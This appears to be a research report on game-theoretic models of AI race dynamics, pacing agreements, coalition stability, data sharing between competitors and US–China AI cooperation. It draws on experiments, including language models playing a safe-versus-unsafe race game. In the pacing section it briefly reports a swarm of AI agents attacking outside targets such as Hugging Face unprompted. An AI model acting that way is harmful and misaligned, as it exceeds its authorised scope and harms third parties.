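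A promise to pace is harder to keep if companies can hide their best models. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model affects profits and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 units at 0.9. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. Pacing tolerates a much longer lag in the more dangerous race because a hidden lead is worth less when a disaster may soon end it.

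Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what they see. They learn only how much safety they must sacrifice to win. When firms can respond, one firm speeding up visibly can lead the other to do the same, and that prospect discourages both from speeding up. Information about capabilities is therefore most useful when it arrives early enough for rivals to react.

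*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will race past a certain point. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

They then suppose that each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, but thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In this middle range, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

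Publishing research goes further than revealing capabilities because it pools the research itself. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce it. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

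Shared risk can also support a narrower exchange. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a self-enforcing pact in which the leading state shares some technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

### When losing is as bad as disaster

A shared risk of disaster does not deter a player from deploying AI if the player expects the disaster to be equally likely whether or not it deploys. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gets V if the AI works, while the other gets nothing. If the AI fails, both players lose D. A player who expects its rival to deploy with the same chance of failure if it waits faces the same expected loss from disaster either way, so D does not affect its decision.

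Suppose the AI has an even chance of working and I is 1. Deploying first is better than waiting if V exceeds 2, regardless of D. If D is 10, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 12. For any V between 2 and 12, a player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

Tan's players act as if d in the pooling example were zero, because they assume their rival will deploy regardless. A binding agreement that made both wait for better safety research would make d positive. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

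A player that distrusts its rival's AI can have more reason to hurry when the potential disaster is larger. If it thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of working and its rival's only 50 percent, it believes that deploying first lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. If D is 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the player. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If both players think this way, each has more reason to race as its fear of disaster grows.

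Enmity also weakens the effect of shared risk. At an enmity of e = 1, a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model gains nothing from preventing a disaster if a rival wins. It would prefer a 1 percent chance of winning safely and a 99 percent chance of disaster to a rival's certain success. Shared risk therefore gives it no reason to accept any agreement that lets a rival win.

Such a team might still accept equal restraint. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins safely a quarter of the time. If both had to choose complete safety, each would win safely half the time. This common interest disappears at e = 2, where the winner's payoff of 1 and the loser's payoff of −1 sum to zero, the same total as in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but do not analyze it, and Stafford and colleagues rule it out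 by assumption.

The relative-position model has the same limit. If everyone loses d, each developer's relative payoff falls by only (1 − β)d, because its rivals lose d too. Without a decisive prize, the three developers' core is non-empty as long as

β ≤ (1.5 + 3d) / (3.75 + 3d).

The highest tolerable β rises from 0.4 without a shared loss to 0.67 at d = 1 and 0.93 at d = 10. No loss is large enough to raise it to 1, because developers who care only about their lead have no reason to avoid a disaster that hurts them all equally.

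## Does describing AI development as a race make pooling harder?

This report has so far treated each developer's relative-position weight β as fixed, but it may depend partly on how people talk about the contest. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric could discourage cooperation and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that it was dangerous to act on the belief that it was.

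### Wanting a lead and expecting to be left out

Talk of a race could make players care more about being ahead, which raises β. It could also make them expect worse behavior from their rivals without changing β. Either effect can stop the three developers from pooling.

Suppose they are still negotiating and nobody has signed anything. If all three sign, each gets 4. A puts probability r on B and C making a deal without it, which would leave A with 2. A can rule this out by pairing with one of them first, and each member of that pair would get 3.5. If A cares only about its own payoff, waiting for the full pool brings it 4 − 2r on average, so it waits as long as r is at most 25 percent. With a concern for relative position, A waits as long as

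r ≤ (0.5 − 1.25β) / (2 − 0.5β).

| Weight on relative position, β | Highest r at which A waits for the full pool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0% |

If β is 0 and r is 20 percent, A waits. A speech that raised r to 30 percent would make A pair off, and so would a speech that raised β to 0.1 without changing r. An observer would see the same two-party deal in both cases, but the remedies differ. Having all three sign at once would bring r close to zero, which is enough to prevent the two-party deal as long as β is below 0.4. Above 0.4, a pair gains by leaving even if nobody fears betrayal.

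### Is the language only reporting a real contest?

People who work in AI say the pressure to compete is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. If this is right, a company that stopped using the word "race" would still lose customers and investors if it fell behind.

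The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives ideas a larger role. It says that several strands of thought led the United States and China into a struggle to dominate AI, including the narrative that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

These accounts are partly about different kinds of rivalry. Competition for customers does not depend on what anyone calls it. But nobody has yet seen a decisive advantage, so people base their expectations of one on arguments and what others say. Race language therefore seems more likely to affect rivalry over a decisive advantage than competition for customers.

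Public statements can also improve expectations. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In the example, this would lower r, because a developer is less likely to expect rivals to make a separate deal when they have publicly asked for a joint one.

### Scoreboards and names

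Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 6 points each. If only one chooses B, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both choose B, neither gets anything. Choosing B against an opponent who chooses A lowers a player's own score by one point and the opponent's by six, so the player prefers B only if β, the weight they give to lowering the opponent's score, exceeds 1/6.

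Psychologists use games like this to separate the wish for a high score from the wish for a lead. In *Relative Gain Maximization in Experimental Games* (1967), David Messick and Warren Thorngate found that players were more inclined to maximize their lead when they could see both players' scores. The payoffs were the same either way, so seeing the other player's score was enough to make people act as if β were higher. AI developers can always see each other's scores, because public rankings list their models side by side.

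A game's name seems to affect how much people cooperate. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. About twice as many cooperated when it was called the Community Game.

In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues investigated why a game's name affects cooperation. They too found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference vanished when the players moved one after the other and when only one of them had a choice to make. If the name had changed how much players wanted to cooperate, it should still have mattered in those versions, so the researchers concluded that it had changed what players expected of each other.

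The first experiment suggests that constant comparison raises β, and the last suggests that labels mainly change expectations. Neither closely resembles AI policy, because they involved pairs of players and small stakes, and the labels referred to markets and communities, not races.

### People in an AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a game much closer to the subject. They paired people online and told them they were companies competing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

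In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

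Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

Expected payoffs calculated from these rules show a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize and expects about 99, even at the highest maximum risk. People can therefore have good reason to choose Unsafe even if they don't care about their rival's payoff, and the experiment does not measure β.

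Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect in either of the two tests they had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked at how the races had unfolded. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, though this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move.

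Matching a rival's last move fits the idea that expectations drive unsafe racing, because that move is the best available evidence of the next one. We would expect anyone who wants the prize to take more risks when behind. Both patterns are associations found after the planned tests had failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as causes. Everyone also had a rival and heard the same description of the game, so we cannot tell from the results whether calling it a race changed anything.

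### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human players. They also measured how heavily a statistical model relied on the rival's last move, one of five pieces of information it used to predict the next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of rival's last move |
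|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely predicted its own next move. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies did this, so each one's last move simply reflected the risk level.

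People also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while three patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games. Simulating a race with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the ways people play.

The closest thing to a test of race language used a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pham and colleagues described the same game to it through eight stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story changed the share of Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. The model also updated the state of the game correctly only 12.5 percent of the time, so its choices are not good evidence of how framing affects a player who understands the stakes.

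Instructions had a far stronger effect. Among the models tested with six assigned attitudes to risk, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. An AI agent negotiating for a company might therefore be very sensitive to whether its instructions describe a race, although this comparison tested instructions about risk rather than rivalry.

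Two of the models also played games with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time. Adding a company also changed the payoffs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more rivals. Companies could not form alliances with each other.

### Role-played races

Alliances do appear in less controlled evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that ran between 2020 and 2024. Participants played governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer then helped the three lead facilitators record their observations.

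Players typically formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Cooperation usually came only when governments initiated it, by nationalizing companies or partnering with them. Players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to keep the winner from deploying its system, although several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

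This resembles the typical result of an empty core, where some players ally and leave a rival outside. However, the evidence consists of the facilitators' recollections, and participants may have brought their own ideas about national loyalty. Every session was also about a race, so no comparison group heard the same situation described another way.

None of these studies measures whether race language changes which coalitions form among three or more players, but a variant of Funaki and colleagues' bargaining game could. Groups of three could bargain over the payoffs in the running example, with the game described to some groups as a race and to others as a joint project. Asking each player beforehand what they expected the others to do would separate the two effects, because a higher β would produce more pairs even among players who expected the others to hold out for the full pool.

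### The pacing debate of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

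1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify them.

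According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the essay ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models for such dangers before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

Martin recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed within a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow. The quick support is consistent with the companies having waited for a sign that others would move too, though it committed most of them to little.

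Amodei still used the language of competition. He argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Anthropic's earlier *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Language like this may help with the second step and hurt the third. Suppose A and B are American developers and C is Chinese, and A and B each put a share z of their comparison on C and the rest on each other. They do better by leaving an equal three-way split once

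β > 1 / (1 + 3z).

With equal weights, z is 1/2 and the limit is 0.4. If talk of a race with China raises z to 0.9, the limit falls to 0.27, although a split that gave C less might still be stable. Such talk also makes A and B more willing to work together. The national blocs in Intelligence Rising fit this pattern.

### Which objections rest on relative position?

The strongest opposition to an AI slowdown came from President Donald Trump. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (CNA, 2026) reports that he demanded the United States keep its lead over China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

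*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the case in more detail. Leavy sees two ways to win, owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and thinks the plan threatens both. Inspections and the power to withdraw a model do not suit software that anyone can download, and China already leads in open-weight models. Leavy reports that users downloaded China's Qwen three billion times in six months, which he thinks gives China leverage in developing countries.

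Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). European governments said halting AI was not an option.

| Objection | Who raised it | Rests on relative position? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would lose its lead | Trump, Leavy | Yes |
| The plan would hold China back | Chinese state media | Yes |
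| A company that slows alone loses out to rivals | The companies, as Martin describes them | Partly, because lost sales also matter |
| A slowdown would hurt investment and the economy | Martin | No |
| The dangers are exaggerated | Trump and his allies | No |

Trump's remark about winning could reflect either a high β or a belief that AI offers a decisive prize, and we cannot tell which from his words alone. Leavy's objection is partly about β and partly about the leverage a lead would bring.

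Both sides saw the plan as a gain for the other, which is odd because a plan cannot hurt both rivals if they care only about their lead and agree on what the plan would do. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs six months to close it. An equal limit that both countries followed would help China only if the United States would otherwise have pulled further ahead.

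The two complaints make more sense if they respond to different parts of the plan. The first two steps would slow only companies in democracies, which could let China catch up. The third, if it worked, could leave China permanently behind. Alternatively, each side may have expected the other to cheat. In either case, the two sides disagreed partly about what would happen, not about how much a lead is worth, and better verification could reduce that part of the disagreement. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making pacing commitments verifiable, but so far the offer covers only companies in the United States.

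The American and Chinese governments kept talking about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that their teams had discussed it during trade consultations. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

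Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on November 19 that, at talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. An incident channel between the two countries may keep one from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would improve their expectations of each other. It does not limit how fast either country develops AI or give either a reason to value its lead less.

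## What have competing AI developers and states pooled so far?

If developers and states care about their lead over rivals, they should readily pool things that don't change anyone's ranking, such as warnings about hackers. They should pool things that could change the ranking, such as chips or research, only with partners and only when doing so puts someone outside the partnership at a disadvantage. The record of 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this prediction, but other explanations fit much of it too.

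### Data sharing between competitors

A company with more data can usually train a better model, so two competitors could both improve by combining their data. But each would also be improving its rival. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, work out when sharing is still worthwhile. In their main example, taxi companies use trip data to schedule drivers more cheaply. A company with n data points has a cost per kilometer of

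a + b/n^k,

where a is the cost with a perfect model and b/n^k is the extra cost of an imperfect one. A smaller k means a harder learning task.

The companies care only about profit. If they compete by choosing how much to supply, a company gains from full sharing when

(2 − γ) × (its own cost saving) > γ × (its current cost advantage over the rival).

γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. Sharing data gives both companies the same costs, so the one with more data loses its advantage. The company with less data always gains.

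At k = 1, the formula implies that the larger company shares only if its rival has more than √(γ/2) times as much data as it does. If the companies compete on price instead, the threshold is √(γ/(2 − γ²)).

| Similarity of products, γ | Least data the rival must have, if companies choose quantities | Least data the rival must have, if they choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 53% |
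| 0.9 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 99% |

As competition grows, a company shares data only with rivals that are nearly its equal. Harder tasks make sharing somewhat easier, because extra data still helps a company that already has a lot. When companies choose quantities and γ = 0.9, reducing k from 1 to 1/2 lowers the limit from 67 to 63 percent.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider a market where customers spend a fixed total on the two products. This is the lottery contest again, with customers' spending as the prize. If the company with more data has half its rival's costs, it earns 44 percent of that spending as profit and the rival earns 11 percent. After sharing, each earns 25 percent. The company with more data never gains by sharing, and the rival could not compensate it, because their combined profit falls from 56 to 50 percent.

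### Sharing without changing the ranking

A company that refuses to share all its data may still share a little. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, when two companies bargain over how much to share, the smaller one shares all its data and the larger one shares only part. With almost identical products and k = 1, the larger company shares about 13 percent of its data if its rival has half as much data, and about 0.1 percent if its rival has a tenth as much.

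Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, design a data-sharing contract that keeps the companies' market shares in the same proportion. They assume that customers tend to choose the company with the more accurate model, and that greater accuracy also helps a company close more sales. Full sharing maximizes total profit, but they consider it very unlikely in practice.

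For example, suppose two companies have models that close 60 and 40 percent of sales, and they split customers 60 to 40. They earn profits of 0.36 and 0.16 per potential customer. If pooling all their data would raise both models to 70 percent, they would split customers equally and earn 0.35 each, so the larger company would refuse.

Under the contract, the larger company receives all the data and the smaller one receives enough to raise its model to about 47 percent. They still split customers 60 to 40, and each company's profit rises by a sixth, to 0.42 for the larger and 0.187 for the smaller. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no other contract would make one company better off without hurting another, and that no company gains by understating how much data it has.

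However, the gap in profits can widen even when shares stay constant. In the example, the larger company gains 0.06 and the smaller one 0.027, so the smaller company would reject the contract if its relative-position weight β were above 0.44. The contract protects companies that fear losing customers, but it would not satisfy a company that was behind and wanted to close the gap.

Federated learning lets organizations train a model together without exchanging their raw data. This helps with privacy, but a rival still gets a better model. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which the members negotiate a limit on how much market share anyone may lose and distribute the model's improvements to stay within that limit.

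### Shutting out a third company

Under the quantity formula, two companies with equal amounts of data always gain by sharing, but three may not be able to agree. With k = 1, a company's extra cost is 1 if it doesn't share, 1/2 if it shares with one other company and 1/3 if all three share.

If two of the three companies drop the third from a full pool, each of the two sees its cost rise by 1/6, while the excluded company's cost rises by 2/3. Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula for three companies implies that the two earn more than before if γ is above 1/2, because they win enough customers from the excluded company to make up for their higher costs.

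When data has only a modest effect on costs, a pool of all three companies still earns the most in total, but any two can do better without the third. By the per-head test for equal players, the core is empty when γ is above 1/2. These companies care only about profit, so competition for customers can produce the same instability as a concern for relative position.

If the companies cannot pay one another, a two-company pool is stable, because neither member would gain by switching to the outsider. In the general model without payments, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that there is always a stable arrangement that puts the companies with the most data in one group and the rest, if any, in another. The proof assumes that companies leave only if they would gain however the others regrouped.

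This caution can produce odd results. If one company has far more data than a second, which has far more than a third, a pool of the two largest counts as stable. The largest would rather be alone but fears that the other two would then join forces, even though the second-largest would lose by sharing with the smallest.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated a game in which companies propose pools in turn, starting with the company that has the most data. They drew the companies' amounts of data at random 10,000 times for each setting. The average pool shrank as products became more alike and as learning became easier.

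### When rivalry protects the public

Cooperation between competitors can also harm the public, as when they form a cartel to raise prices. In 1996, the economist Carl Lundgren proposed preventing this by paying managers according to their firm's profit relative to its competitors'. His *Method and apparatus for preventing oligopoly collusion* explains that this puts the managers in a zero-sum game, so they gain nothing when collusion raises everyone's profit.

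Suppose three identical companies can make a product at no cost, and its price starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each unit sold. If they compete by choosing quantities, standard theory gives the following profits.

| Arrangement | Each cartel member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| No cartel | no members | 6.25 |
| Cartel of two | 5.56 | 11.11 |
| Cartel of three | 8.33 | no outsider |

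Managers who keep a share of their own company's profit would like a cartel of three, but those paid only for their lead over rivals would not, because that lead is zero with or without the cartel. A cartel of two would be worse for them. Its members would cut production while the outsider benefited from the higher price, leaving each member 2.78 behind its rivals' average.

The motive to form a cartel disappears entirely only when the relative weight is complete. At β = 0.5, the cartel of three still raises each manager's relative payoff from 3.13 to 4.17. Relative pay also gives managers a reason to sabotage competitors.

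Payoffs based on relative position would discourage two AI companies from raising prices together, but not from pooling research against a third, because a price cartel helps the outsider and a data pool hurts it. So a regulator that welcomes rivalry because it prevents cartels should not expect it to prevent exclusive research alliances.

### What AI companies have pooled

The companies have pooled safety work most openly. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models. Each gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed, but did not share the weights, which would have let the other company copy the models. Knowing how often a rival's model misbehaves may help a company sell against it, but doesn't help the company much in building a stronger model.

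In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They all face the same attackers, so one company can protect another by sharing a warning, without losing much of its lead.

Companies also pool safety testing through governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. All five companies can thus submit to testing without showing unreleased models to one another.

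A separate executive order in June created a voluntary process under which companies give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Tanner and colleagues add that in July, a Chinese research academy called on organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.

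Competing AI developers also share standards for agents, which directly affect their products. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed their own agent projects to the new foundation. Anyone can use the standards. They make all the companies' agents more useful, while the companies still compete on their models.

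Deals for computing power are harder to reconcile with a strong concern for rank. In October 2025, Google agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million of its AI chips, although the two companies sell competing models. The next month, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. In the same deal, Microsoft, already a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

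These deals could clearly change the ranking. Google and Microsoft get paid for the computing power, and as shareholders they also gain if Anthropic does well. Each deal also strengthens its parties against outside companies, as the prediction requires. But almost any deal between two companies in a crowded industry would do the same, so these deals are weak evidence for the prediction.

Developers of open-weight models share even more, since every rival can download their models. This only partly fits the prediction. A developer that is behind has less of a lead to lose, and its free models can draw customers away from the leader. The leading American companies have kept their best models closed. But a follower that publishes its weights also helps other followers, and a company concerned only with its rank would avoid that unless it gained something else, such as users or outside improvements.

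No leading developer has merged its main research program with another's. This is the clearest difference between the theory and what has happened, because an empty core typically leads two companies to ally against a third.

### What states have pooled

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that coordinates the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centers. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration when it began in December 2025 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August the group had 25 signatories.

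Pax Silica does not include China. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge".

The members have committed little so far. The declaration is nonbinding, and Tanner and colleagues report that the United States expected to fund three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each. One plan is to certify and track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The members coordinate the inputs to AI, but the declaration does not require American companies to share their best models.

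In November 2026, ten of the participants signed a stricter text, the San Francisco Declaration, to protect sensitive technology from unauthorized transfer. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

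China has built its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

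The organization's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. None of this requires China to give up its lead over the other members.

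China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and that the organization was not yet fully operational.

Each group therefore centers on one of the two leading AI powers. Neither power has joined the other's group, and no other member of either group could easily overtake that group's leader.

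Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so joining one does not rule out joining the other. Pax Silica's growth fits poorly with Riker's prediction that coalitions admit no more members than they need to win. But the leader has less reason to keep the group small if each new partner supplies something useful and adds little burden.

### Withholding and selling chips

Export controls withhold resources instead of pooling them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

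In December 2025, Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A state that cared only about its lead over one rival would allow such sales only if it benefited at least as much as the rival did. The decision therefore suggests that the US government would trade some of its lead for money, or that it thought sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The United States has since tightened its policy again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce with China.

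The United States and China have found it easier to agree on rules that restrain both. At Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, they agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which likewise gives neither side stronger AI.

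Nearly every state can also share scientific evidence about AI. A UN scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions, presented its first report to a meeting of all 193 UN member states in July 2026. Its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at the working level.

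### A joint laboratory

A joint international laboratory would pool what matters most to the ranking. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly own it and ban such work elsewhere. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, usually with less control over outside research.

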